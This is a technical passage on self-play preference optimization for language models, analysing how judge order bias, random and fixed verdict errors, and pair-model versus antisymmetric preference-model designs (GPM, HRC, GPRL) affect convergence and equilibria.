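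Later the model gives one answer almost exclusively until the answer that beats it becomes common enough to take over. While one answer dominates, the answer it beats becomes rarer at a rate of 0.46. In the next phase that answer recovers at a rate of only 0.22, so each phase lasts about 0.46/0.22 ≈ 2.1 times as long as the one before. Because the phases keep lengthening, the average policy doesn't settle at the even split either.

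With b = −1 the numbers are reversed. Winning adds 0.46 to a copy's score and losing subtracts 0.22, so the policy gains by differing from its opponent and spirals in towards the even split by the same factor per lap. At a step size above about 2, however, each update overshoots so far that the policy moves outwards. An unbiased judge is the boundary case between spiralling inwards and outwards, and the policy circles for very small steps and drifts slowly outwards for larger ones.

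A KL penalty stops the outward spiral if τ is greater than g/3, which is 0.04 for b = 1. That threshold is well below the values at which the general theorems guarantee convergence, but five times the strength that Munos and colleagues used. At their strength, τ = 0.008, the penalty keeps the model from giving one answer exclusively, but the policy continues to cycle because the only symmetric equilibrium, the even split, is unstable. Cycling at this τ only requires b to exceed about 0.17, which corresponds to a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 54% of the time.

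The three judges that Zhang and colleagues studied favour the second answer, so they would stabilise this game if the policy's answer came first. If it came second, the bonus would work in the policy's favour:

| Judge | Bonus for the policy's answer in second position | D for equal answers | D at a margin of 2 | KL strength that stops the outward spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
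| GPT-4o-mini | 1.14 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.043 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 4.70 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.008 |

The required penalty peaks at about 0.048, for a bonus near 1.7. The most biased judge needs the weakest penalty because its gap is close to one for all pairs in this game, and so nearly constant. But that judge also gives the weakest signal about which answer is better.

These thresholds assume that the judge's verdicts are random with probability J. If the judge instead runs at temperature 0 and picks the first answer whenever d + b is positive, a bonus of 1 is too small to overturn a margin of 2. Every verdict between different answers is then correct, and a swap test on such pairs would find no inconsistency. The bias affects the verdict only when an answer is compared with a copy of itself, where the first copy always wins. This gives g = 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and stopping the spiral takes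 a KL strength above 0.17, four times as much as with random verdicts.

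## Random errors in the judge

A judge can also give contradictory verdicts when a developer repeats a query exactly, with the same answers in the same order. Researchers usually call this noise. Whether it averages out, as they expect, depends on how the errors arise. The table applies to a judge that would be antisymmetric if it made no errors.

| Kind of error | Antisymmetry gap D | Effect on the game |
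|---|---|---|
| Every verdict flips with the same probability | zero | preferences weaken relative to the KL penalty |
| Flip rate depends on which position the verdict favours | the same for every pair | preferences weaken relative to the KL penalty |
| Fresh error in each query, zero on average | zero on average | none, but updates become noisier |
| Error fixed once for each ordered pair | random, different for each pair | equilibrium shifts and may lose uniqueness or stability |
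| Flip rate depends on the pair | zero if the rate is the same in both orders | some preferences weaken more than others |

The calculations behind the table are short derivations, like those in the earlier sections.

### Flips at a fixed rate

Suppose a slip reverses each verdict with probability ε, perhaps because a labeler clicks the wrong button. An answer then wins if it deserved to win and no slip occurred, or if it deserved to lose and one did:

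P_ε(y, y') = (1 − ε)P(y, y') + ε[1 − P(y, y')] = ε + (1 − 2ε)P(y, y')

The two values for a pair add up to 2ε + (1 − 2ε) = 1, so the oracle stays antisymmetric. If ε is below 1/2, the errors don't change which answers do best against a given opponent, so they don't change the equilibrium without a KL penalty.

With a penalty, the flips shrink every difference in win probability by a factor of 1 − 2ε but leave the penalty at full strength. The equilibrium is therefore the one that an error-free judge would produce with a KL strength of

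τ/(1 − 2ε)

The effective regularization strength is τ/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25τ at ε = 0.1, 2τ at ε = 0.25 and 5τ at ε = 0.4, so the trained model stays closer to the reference policy than the developer intended. A developer who knows ε can correct for this by multiplying τ by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.1, this would lower the τ of 0.008 used by Munos and colleagues to 0.0064.

Flips at a fixed rate can't make an existing gap worse, because they multiply D by 1 − 2ε as well.

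The flip rate may also depend on position. Let ε₁ be the probability that a verdict for the first-shown answer turns into one for the second, and ε₂ the probability of the reverse. Then

J(y, y') = ε₂ + (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)P(y, y')

and D = ε₂ − ε₁ for every pair, including an answer paired with itself. A constant gap doesn't change any best reply, so the only strategic effect is again a stronger penalty, now τ/(1 − ε₁ − ε₂). With ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.15, the gap is 0.1. Such flips are a more realistic version of the constant order bonus, because they never produce a probability above one.

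### Fresh errors in each query

Flips also make individual verdicts less predictable, but even a perfect oracle's verdicts vary. When P(a, b) = 0.7, it picks a in about 70% of queries and b in the rest. If each query's error averages to zero, the expected update is the same as in the error-free game.

As mentioned earlier, Zhou and colleagues prove for EGPO that errors of this kind only add a constant to the bound on the expected distance from equilibrium. If P is antisymmetric and the errors are independent across answers, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², the constant is

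4σ² log(3n)/τ

Suppose there are n = 1,000 possible answers and τ = 0.008. If the developer averages N win-or-lose verdicts per answer in each step, σ² is at most 1/(4N) and the constant is about 1,000/N. Reducing the constant to 0.1 then takes 10,000 verdicts per answer in every step.

The bound is probably pessimistic, since the constant doesn't depend on the step size. Each error enters the log-probabilities multiplied by η, and the penalty then shrinks it by a factor of 1 − ητ per round. If one ignores the feedback through later win rates, the accumulated error settles at a variance of about

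ησ²/(2τ)

so halving the step size halves the variance. Without a penalty, nothing pulls old errors back, and they accumulate like a random walk.

Zhou and colleagues list the effect of such noise as "not provided" for the other algorithms they compare, including SPO. However, an appendix by Swamy and colleagues covers a related case, in which each round draws two answers from the current policy and compares them once. The algorithm divides the result by the probability of drawing the answer, which makes the estimated loss correct on average. With some extra exploration, the average policy still approaches the max-min policy at a rate of about 1/√T. The theorem holds whether the result counts for the first answer, for the second or partly for each. These choices agree on average only if the oracle is antisymmetric.

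Errors that don't average to zero are harder to remove. Horwitz and colleagues encounter them in their risk-sensitive version of NLHF, because most measures of risk can't be estimated without bias from a finite sample. They note that the resulting error floor "does not vanish with the step size". To remove the bias, they add a second, faster process that tracks it.

### Errors that stay fixed

To save queries, a developer may collect m votes on each ordered pair and reuse the results throughout training. The estimates of P(a, b) and P(b, a) then contain separate sampling errors, and more training doesn't average them out. Even if the judge is antisymmetric, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of

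√(2P(1 − P)/m)

which is about 0.71/√m for evenly matched answers. That is 0.14 with 25 votes per order and 0.07 with 100.

Meeting the convergence bounds takes far more votes, because max|D| must be below 2τ for a unique equilibrium and at most τ for Nash-MD. At τ = 0.008, the standard deviation of D for a single pair falls to 2τ at about 1,950 votes per order and to τ at about 7,800. The largest |D| among many pairs will be several standard deviations.

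Fortunately, independent errors partly cancel when a policy spreads its probability over many answers. Take n equally good answers that the policy gives about equally often. By a standard result on random matrices, the largest eigenvalue of S is then about 0.71√(n/m), so a small deviation from the even split grows at a rate of at most

0.71/√(mn) − τ

per unit of step size. At τ = 0.008, this is negative once mn exceeds about 7,800. With 100 answers, 78 votes per order would be enough to keep the even split stable. A policy that concentrates on a few answers gets much less of this benefit.

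If the judge has no order bias, the developer can pool the two estimates. Writing P̂ for an estimated probability, the pooled value is

Q(a, b) = [P̂(a, b) + 1 − P̂(b, a)]/2

After pooling, Q(a, b) + Q(b, a) = 1 exactly, and the variance is P(1 − P)/(2m), half that of either estimate alone. Pooling uses only votes that have already been collected.

Pooling the votes from both orders restores the guarantees for the game that Q describes, but Q still differs from P. With 25 votes per order, the pooled estimate for two equally good answers has a standard deviation of 0.07. If it favours answer a by that much and τ is 0.008, the trained model gives answer a about exp(0.07/0.008) ≈ 6,000 times as often as answer b, assuming that the reference policy gives both equally often. Training converges reliably, but to a preference that arose from sampling error. Reducing the standard deviation of Q to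 τ would take about 3,900 votes for this pair alone.

### What repeated runs measure

If a judge picks answer a with probability p and can't declare a tie, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99. The payoff in a preference game is p itself, so such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is wrong. A judge that always gives the same answer may be repeating the same mistake, which repeated queries don't average out.

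Setting a model's temperature to 0 should make its output repeatable, but some variation remains. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0. The flip rate was the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts, including changes to or from a tie. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that rounding differences and the way cloud servers group requests cause the variation, but didn't test this.

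In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari also reversed the order of the answers. The flip rate was 6.2% in one order and 7.6% in the other for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.9% in both for Claude Haiku 4.5. Equal flip rates don't show that D is zero, however. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time in either order has a flip rate of 18% in both, and its D is 0.8. (The judges in the pilot were not so extreme, since the same model won overall in both orders.)

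Averaging the two orders does not remove this variation either. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to the Arena-Hard prompts in both orders and averaged the two verdicts. Between identical runs at temperature 0, 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss, while the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Identical runs should produce a near-even split whether or not the judge is right on average, so the split isn't evidence that the errors average to zero.

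Yorke also tested instructions that asked for a verdict without any reasoning and dropped several other requirements. The judge became more consistent, changing its verdict between runs on only 5.6% of prompts, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The new instructions therefore changed the judge's preferences as well as reducing the noise.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare closely matched answers to 29 questions, judging each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. A few questions with nearly evenly split verdicts raised this average, and the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The order of the answers varied at random, so some of the disagreement may come from order bias.

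Matching the 50-vote majority with 95% probability took 11 votes on average. Yagubyan recommends repeated votes for evaluation, but in a preference game a majority vote changes the payoff. If an answer wins 60% of single verdicts, it wins about 75% of 11-vote majorities. A judge that picks the answer shown first 60% of the time in both orders has D = 0.2, and 11-vote majorities would raise this to about 0.51. Using the share of votes as the payoff reduces the noise without changing P or D.

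### Error rates that depend on the pair

Judges change their answers more often on pairs where their preference is weak. Yorke used one run to measure the margin by which the judge preferred one answer, and two other runs to count changes in the outcome. The outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts with no preference, 33.8% at the smallest nonzero margin, 17.6% at the next, and about 5% at the two largest.

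Brocai and Becker argue that even a good judge should sometimes change its answer on a close pair, but that a change on a pair with a clear winner is strong evidence of an error. Close pairs and a high error rate both produce frequent changes, so Yorke's figures alone can't show which is the cause.

Suppose the error rate varies between pairs, so that the judge flips its verdict on a and b with probability ε(a, b). If the rate is the same in both orders, the oracle remains antisymmetric, but the margin for each pair is multiplied by 1 − 2ε(a, b), which can differ between pairs. Without a KL penalty, an answer that beats all others remains the equilibrium as long as every flip rate is below 1/2. If the preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium changes.

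In Swamy and colleagues' formula for three answers in a cycle, each answer's equilibrium share is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the Condorcet example, all three margins are equal, so each answer gets a third. If the judge flips 25% of its verdicts between y₁ and y₂ but makes no errors about y₃, the margin between y₁ and y₂ halves. The equilibrium share of y₃ then falls to 20%, and the shares of y₁ and y₂ rise to 40% each.

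If the flip rate also depends on which answer comes first, the identity fails. With ε(a, b) now the rate when a comes first, the gap is

D(a, b) = 2[ε(b, a) − ε(a, b)]K(a, b)

where K(a, b) = P(a, b) − 1/2 is the error-free margin. For example, let a deserve to win 90% of the time, and let the judge flip 10% of verdicts when a comes first and 20% when b does. Then a wins 82% of the time when it comes first and b wins 26% when it comes first, which adds up to 1.08. If the rate further depends on which position the verdict favours, D has no simple form and has to come from measurement.

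### Self-play with flipped preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO in simulated control tasks. The judge preferred whichever of two runs earned more reward, but each preference flipped independently with probability ε. SPO scored each new run by its win rate against the 100 most recent runs. The baseline fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then trained on that model's rewards. Both methods could request new comparisons throughout training.

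Without flips, SPO matched or beat the baseline. With flips, it did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward model averaging over many noisy comparisons, whereas SPO uses the win rates directly. At ε = 0.1, flips would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to a win rate over 100 comparisons and shrink the differences between runs by 20%.

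The flip rate was the same for every pair and in both orders, so the expected game stayed antisymmetric. The experiment therefore measures the harm from weaker and noisier feedback, but not the effect of a gap. None of the papers cited so far isolates the effect of a gap by training the same policy on two oracles that differ only in D.

Another of Swamy and colleagues' experiments does use an asymmetric oracle, apparently by accident. In the printed code for a simulated four-legged robot, 30% of the preference score depends on distance from the origin. If two runs both end more than 10 units away, each receives the full 0.3, so this part of their scores adds up to 0.6 instead of 0.3. The robot still learned to circle the origin as intended. If nearly all runs ended beyond 10 units, the excess would be almost constant and therefore harmless. But we can't tell whether the asymmetry mattered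 without a corrected version for comparison.

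## Preference models that read two answers at once, and models built to be antisymmetric

Self-play needs very many comparisons, so developers often use a *preference model*, a language model trained on labelled pairs of answers, as the oracle. Many of these are *pair models*, which read both answers in a single input. Like a prompted judge, a pair model can change its verdict when the answers swap places. Other designs encode each answer separately and combine the results in a formula that is antisymmetric for any pair.

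### The T5X model and its loss

Munos and colleagues built their pair model from T5X, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They tell the model that it is an expert summary rater, show it a text followed by "Summary 1" and "Summary 2", and ask it to answer 1 or 2. They then pass the model's last raw score for one arbitrarily chosen token through the logistic function, instead of using the reply itself. The result, between 0 and 1, is P(y, y'), where y is Summary 1.

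The preference model treats a query with the summaries swapped as a new input with its own raw score, and nothing in its design makes the two probabilities add up to one. During self-play, the current policy's answer is always Summary 1. If the preference model tends to pick Summary 1 in close calls, this has the same effect as scoring ties as wins, which rewards copying.

The training set contained 92,820 comparisons. On a test set of pairs with high-confidence labels, the pair model's accuracy peaked at about 0.78, against 0.76 for a reward model of the same size, which scores one summary at a time. The loss that Munos and colleagues print for the pair model is the average of

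−log P(winner, loser)

A model that returns 1 for every input reduces this loss to zero. To see what is missing, let p be the share of people who prefer y to y'. The expected loss for this pair is

−p log P(y, y') − (1 − p) log P(y', y)

If the two probabilities can vary independently, the minimum is at P(y, y') = P(y', y) = 1. If P(y', y) must equal 1 − P(y, y'), the minimum is at P(y, y') = p, the solution Munos and colleagues state. A model trained with this formula therefore learns nothing about preferences unless it is antisymmetric. The reward model's loss, −log σ[r(winner) − r(loser)], avoids this problem because raising one score relative to another lowers the reverse probability.

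The printed accuracy measure has the same flaw. It counts a test pair as correct if P(winner, loser) is at least 0.5, so a model that always returns 1 would score 100%. The trained model scored 78%, so it did not collapse to that answer, and the actual code probably shuffled the summaries or used labels that the formula omits. But if the winner was always Summary 1 in the test pairs, a mild preference for the first position would raise the pair model's accuracy and not the reward model's, which could explain some of the two-point difference.

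The standard remedy is to shuffle the two answers in each pair and label the pair 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. The loss for each order is then binary cross-entropy. If one answer beats the other with probability p, this loss is lowest when the model outputs p with that answer first and 1 − p with it second, so a perfectly fitted model is antisymmetric.

An imperfectly fitted model need not be antisymmetric, and the loss barely increases when it isn't. Suppose two summaries are equally good and the model returns 0.508 in both orders. D is then 0.016, the limit for a unique equilibrium at the KL strength of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, but the loss rises by only about 0.00013, from 0.693. With 92,820 examples, training can estimate the average bias towards one position to within about 0.002, but a constant bias is harmless. There is far less data for estimating the gap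 on any particular pair.

The published results for the T5X model, like those for PaLM 2, can't show how large the gap was. Munos and colleagues report a table of regularized preferences based on 1,000 comparisons per entry, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, yet the two entries for each pair of policies add up to exactly 1.000. They describe putting one policy's summary first and don't mention a second measurement in the reverse order, so half of the entries were probably calculated by subtracting the other half from one.

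### PairRM and other pair models

PairRM, the oracle in SPPO, is a pair model by Jiang and co-authors. Dong and co-authors later trained a LLaMA-based pair model for online iterative RLHF, which repeatedly collects new comparisons on the current policy's answers. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why the order of the answers affects such models. PairRM's input consists of the prompt, the first answer and the second answer, separated by special markers, and a classifier uses the output at the last position. Swapping the answers changes the position codes of their words. In models with *causal attention*, where each word can draw only on earlier words, the model also processes the second answer in light of the first, but processes the first without access to the second.

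In T5X, the position codes and the labels "Summary 1" and "Summary 2" are sources of asymmetry, but causal attention is not, because a separate encoder reads the whole input in both directions.

Zhang and colleagues write that shuffling the training pairs reduces the problem but leaves the output "still highly asymmetric". They give no measurement, so it is unclear whether the gap for a typical pair is 0.01, which is near the limit the theorems permit, or 0.3, which is far beyond it.

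SPPO could provide the missing number at little cost, because it already averages each answer's probability of beating the K answers in a sample, including itself. By a short derivation, the mean of these K win rates is

1/2 + (average of D over the K² ordered pairs)/2

With an antisymmetric oracle, the mean is 1/2 for every prompt and any set of answers. A mean of 0.55 means the average gap is 0.1. Positive and negative gaps can cancel, so a developer should also compare the two entries for each pair, which are already in memory if the program queried both orders. If it queried one order and filled in the other by subtraction, the mean will be 1/2 whether or not the model is antisymmetric.

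Pair models are also expensive. Comparing five answers in both orders takes 20 queries, and comparing 64 answers takes 4,032.

### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues propose a model that is antisymmetric by design and can still represent preference cycles. Their *General Preference Model* (GPM) reads the prompt with one answer at a time and turns each answer y into a vector v, called its embedding, with 2k coordinates. The coordinates form k pairs. A fixed matrix R rotates each pair by a quarter turn:

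R = [0 −1; 1 0] for each pair, so that R(a, b) = (−b, a)

The score of y against y' is the inner product of the rotated first vector and the second vector, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

s(y, y') = ⟨Rv, v'⟩ and P(y, y') = σ[s(y, y')]

With one pair of coordinates, v = (a, b) and v' = (a', b'), the score is

s(y, y') = ab' − a'b

Swapping the answers changes the sign of the score, and σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1, so the two probabilities add up to one. An answer scores ab − ab = 0 against itself, which gives a probability of 1/2. Both properties hold however well the model is trained. The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to v'. An answer therefore beats those whose vectors lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own.

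This is enough to reproduce the Condorcet cycle. Place three answers at equal distances around a circle:

| Answer | Embedding | Score against the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 0.866 |
| y₂ | (−0.5, 0.866) | 0.866 |
| y₃ | (−0.5, −0.866) | 0.866 |

Each answer beats the next, and y₃ beats y₁. The model also multiplies the score from each pair of coordinates by a positive weight that depends only on the prompt. With a weight of 0.8, each score becomes 0.693, and σ(0.693) = 2/3, as in the original example. Because the weight is the same in both orders, the scores stay antisymmetric.

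The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If every embedding has the form (r, 1), where r is the answer's score, then s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y').

Separate embeddings also limit how differently the model can treat near-copies. Since ⟨Rv, v⟩ = 0, the score equals ⟨Rv, v' − v⟩. In the implementation, all embeddings have length one, so the score can't exceed the distance between the two embeddings times the largest weight. Two paraphrases with nearly the same embedding therefore get a score near zero, whereas PairRM often gave near-certain verdicts on such pairs. (The guarantee is weaker in practice, because the training loss divides the score by 0.1 before converting it to a probability, and two paraphrases might have different embeddings.)

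Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedding can represent any antisymmetric preferences among a finite number of answers. Let M be any n × n matrix of scores with M(i, j) = −M(j, i). Then there are n vectors with 2n coordinates each, and a matrix R made of quarter-turn blocks, that reproduce every entry of M. In the proof, n of each answer's coordinates are a marker, with a 1 in that answer's position and 0 elsewhere. The other n hold the answer's row of M, with every entry halved. When two answers are compared, each marker selects the matching entry from the other answer's row, and R combines the two halved entries into M(i, j). If n is even, n coordinates are enough.

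The number of coordinates in the theorem grows with the number of answers, but the tested models had between two and eight coordinates. With 2k coordinates, the score matrix has rank at most 2k, however many answers there are, so the tested models can represent only a small part of what the theorem covers.

The model's computation grows more slowly with the number of answers than a pair model's. To evaluate K answers, it makes K passes through the language model, then computes the K² scores as inner products of very short vectors.

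| Design | Passes for K answers, both orders | Do P(y, y') and P(y', y) sum to one? | Can it represent cycles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | K | always | no |
| Pair model | K(K − 1) | only if training achieves it | yes |
| General Preference Model | K | always | yes, within its rank |

### Cycles, benchmarks and longer answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates several answers per prompt on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They judged each link in a cycle on a different criterion, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and so on. On four such datasets, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of preferences correctly. A Bradley–Terry model predicted 50.0% correctly on one dataset and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others.

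The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. But a ranking of three answers can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the most it can score is 66.7%, and three of the four results are close to that. The test also reused the training dataset with different comparison pairs, after 50 passes over the data, so it shows that the embedding can store cycles but not that it generalises to new ones.

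RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. The General Preference Model scored higher on it than Bradley–Terry when both were trained on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons. When built on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, the General Preference Model scored between 80.3% and 82.3%, depending on the number of coordinates, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored between 91.4% and 91.9%, against 90.6%.

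Zhang and colleagues then used both models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and with *General Preference Optimization* (GPO), a variant that replaces the win probability with the score s. GPO's convergence proof also depends on antisymmetry, since it uses the fact that a policy scores exactly zero against itself. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0 after each of three training rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The General Preference Model led to higher win rates than Bradley–Terry in all twelve comparisons (two training methods, two model sizes and three rounds), by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

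Once AlpacaEval adjusted for length, however, the General Preference Model did worse in ten of the twelve. After three rounds of GPO with the 8-billion-parameter preference models, answers averaged 3,249 tokens under the General Preference Model and 1,969 under Bradley–Terry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embedding may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. It may also have learned to favour length itself.

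None of these comparisons shows whether antisymmetry helps, because the Bradley–Terry model is antisymmetric too. Any difference must come from the richer embedding or from how well each model trained. Testing antisymmetry would require comparing the General Preference Model with a pair model trained on the same data, and then using both for self-play.

### An answer that beats a whole cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the embedding mixes rankings with cycles and may be unable to represent both at once. For example, two coordinates can't represent three answers that form a cycle and a fourth that beats all of them. The three would have to lie within half a turn anticlockwise from the fourth, but answers in that half-turn are ranked by their angles and can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that a cycle with a dominant answer requires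 at least four coordinates.

They also state that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle that the model cannot represent together with a dominant answer. Whether this is true depends on how much of the cycle the model has to preserve. If it only has to preserve the preferences between neighbouring answers, four coordinates are enough for a cycle of any length and a dominant answer. Two coordinates place the answers around a circle, and the other two hold a Bradley–Terry score that ranks the dominant answer above the rest.

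The claim is correct if the model has to reproduce the exact scores, and the Condorcet example shows why. The three embeddings in the table add up to zero, so any new answer's average score against them is also zero, and it can't beat all three. With eight coordinates, the same is true of nine answers if each beats the next four by the same margin.

This limitation matters for NLHF because the equilibrium should always give an answer that beats every other. A model that can't represent such an answer defines a different game. Even if every guarantee holds, self-play may converge to that game's equilibrium and produce a policy that people would not prefer.

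Huang and colleagues propose the *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic* model (HRC), which adds a separate Bradley–Terry score to the embedding:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + vᵀWv'

where W is a matrix with Wᵀ = −W. Both parts change sign when the answers trade places, so the model is still antisymmetric. The intention is for r to hold the ranking and the embeddings only the cycles. This requires the embeddings to average to zero, since otherwise vᵀWv' also gives some answers a higher average score than others. In one trained model with two embedding coordinates, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, more than half the length of a single embedding, so the part meant for cycles probably holds some of the ranking as well, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

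They compared the three designs on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark with four answers per question:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 55.3% to 56.4% | 57.1% to 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.1% | 69.7% to 70.1% | 70.7% to 71.0% |

The ranges cover two embedding sizes. The General Preference Model's large lead over Bradley–Terry on the original RewardBench has almost disappeared here, even though the models use the same base models and training data from the same collection. HRC leads by about one point.

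Huang and colleagues highlight HRC's results on Ties, a category of questions with several equally valid answers. The category tests whether a model separates right answers from wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer over another, though HRC has no way to declare a tie. HRC scored 39.2% with Gemma, against 37.3% for Bradley–Terry, and 74.5% with Llama, against 73.5%. All the published Ties scores are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that there were 102 test questions and that HRC led by two questions with Gemma and one with Llama.

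For training, they combine HRC with a version of SPPO that changes the game over time. In round t, the ranking part of the score has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part has weight 1 − 1/√t, so cycles have no influence in the first round and gain influence later. The payoff is antisymmetric in every round, and the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the full game as the number of rounds grows. But the reported experiments run for at most three rounds, and in the third the weights are still 1.58 and 0.42. With Gemma as the preference model, this schedule reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 1.75 points above HRC with ordinary SPPO.

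### Keeping the subspaces separate

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) keep the original embedding but criticise how GPO uses it. They argue that each pair of coordinates, or *subspace*, captures a different aspect of quality, and that adding the subspaces' scores into one number lets training exploit whichever aspect is easiest to increase.

GPRL builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each compares with the group. In each of three subspaces, GPRL calculates each answer's average score against the others and divides it by the standard deviation of these averages within the group. It then adds up the results, using the model's weight for each subspace. If a monitor finds that the differences between answers are becoming concentrated in one subspace, it lowers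 that subspace's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

With an 8-billion-parameter preference model, GPRL reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward. Its answers averaged 1,600 tokens, about half the length of those from GPO with the same kind of preference model. With only one subspace, GPRL reached 44.2%, so most of the gain comes from using several subspaces. All versions are antisymmetric, so these results don't show a benefit of antisymmetry either.

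GPRL also no longer solves the game that the preference model defines. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves antisymmetry within a group, because the divisor is the same in both orders, but it changes the relative weights of the subspaces whenever the policy's answers change. If the answers barely differ in one subspace, those small differences receive a large weight. The payoffs shift as the policy learns, so the convergence theorems for a fixed game don't apply. Umer and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for the monitor's feedback loop, and they warn that the normalisation "will faithfully amplify whatever biases the GPM already encodes".

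### What an antisymmetric model learns from a biased judge

An antisymmetric model has only one number to fit for each pair, even if the labels come from a judge whose two answers contradict each other. A short derivation shows which number it learns. Let the judge be J, and suppose a share w of the labels for answers a and b come from queries that show a first. The cross-entropy loss is smallest at

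P(a, b) = w J(a, b) + (1 − w) [1 − J(b, a)]

If both orders are equally common in the training data, the learned preference is 1/2 + K(a, b), where K is the skew part of the judge's preferences. The model drops the symmetric part, so training on this data has the same effect as symmetrization. If one order is more common, some of the symmetric part remains in the learned preference.

The earlier judge with J(a, b) = 0.7 and J(b, a) = 0.5 illustrates the difference:

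| Order shown to the judge | Learned P(a, b) | Learned P(b, a) |
|---|---|---|
| each order half the time | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| a always first | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| b always first | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learned probabilities sum to one in every row, but only the first row is free of the symmetric part. Developers therefore need to vary the order of the answers when they collect the labels. Shuffling the pairs during training can't undo the effect of having always shown b first, which could happen if, for instance, labelers always see the new model's answer before the old one's.

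The same formula also covers ties. In the 50/30/20 example, the labels give a and b win rates of 50% and 30% if ties count as losses, and 70% and 50% if they count as wins. When both orders are equally common, an antisymmetric model learns P(a, b) = 0.6 in either case, the same value as if ties counted as half-wins. The architecture therefore removes the effect of an accidental choice of scoring rule that would have distorted a pair model.

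However, the model can't distinguish this pair from one in which a wins 60%, b wins 40% and there are no ties. Likewise, a probability of 1/2 may mean either that everyone finds the two answers equally good or that people are sharply divided. A developer who needs the distinction could add Rao and Kupper's tie threshold to the model and score the ties as half-wins. The embedding stays the same. Answer y then wins with probability σ[s(y, y') − c] and y' with probability σ[−s(y, y') − c], where c ≥ 0 sets the threshold.

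Order effects in the labels are harder to detect with an antisymmetric model, because the model passes every swap test. Its inconsistency rate is zero whether its labels came from careful experts or from a judge that strongly favours one position. The swap test has to be run on the source of the labels instead.

This loses useful information when the bias depends on the answers. The earlier judge, which gives a first-shown answer a bonus of 0.03 if it is short and 0.07 if it is long, has a gap of 0.06 for two short answers, 0.10 for a mixed pair and 0.14 for two long ones. Length clearly affects its order bias. An antisymmetric model trained on equal numbers of labels in both orders hides this pattern but, like averaging, keeps half of the difference between the bonuses.

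A developer can keep the evidence of order bias by recording which answer came first and fitting a constant log-odds bonus b for position alongside the score s, much as *BayesJudge* does for prompted judges. The developer can inspect the estimate of b and then set b to zero for self-play. A constant would miss a bonus that varies with answer length, but comparing the fitted model's errors in the two orders could reveal that variation.

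Recording the position does not correct biases unrelated to order. If labelers prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, they will do so in both orders. Their preferences then satisfy the identity exactly, and any accurate preference model will learn the bias.

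## Averaging or shuffling the two orders, and what it costs

A developer who already has a judge with an order bias can keep it and change how training uses its verdicts. The usual repair is *symmetrization*, which replaces the judge's output with

Q(y, y') = [J(y, y') + 1 − J(y', y)]/2

J(y, y') is the probability that y wins when it comes first, and 1 − J(y', y) is the probability that it wins when it comes second. For any judge at all,

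Q(y, y') + Q(y', y) = [J(y, y') + 1 − J(y', y) + J(y', y) + 1 − J(y, y')]/2 = 1

To see what remains, substitute J = 1/2 + K + S. When the answers trade places, K changes sign and S doesn't, so J(y', y) = 1/2 − K(y, y') + S(y, y') and

Q(y, y') = 1/2 + K(y, y')

Symmetrization removes S, and every guarantee of NLHF then holds for the game with payoff Q. In the rock-paper-scissors example with a log-odds bonus of 1, self-play without symmetrization spiralled outwards unless the KL strength exceeded 0.04. With symmetrization, any positive KL strength stops the spiral if the steps are small enough.

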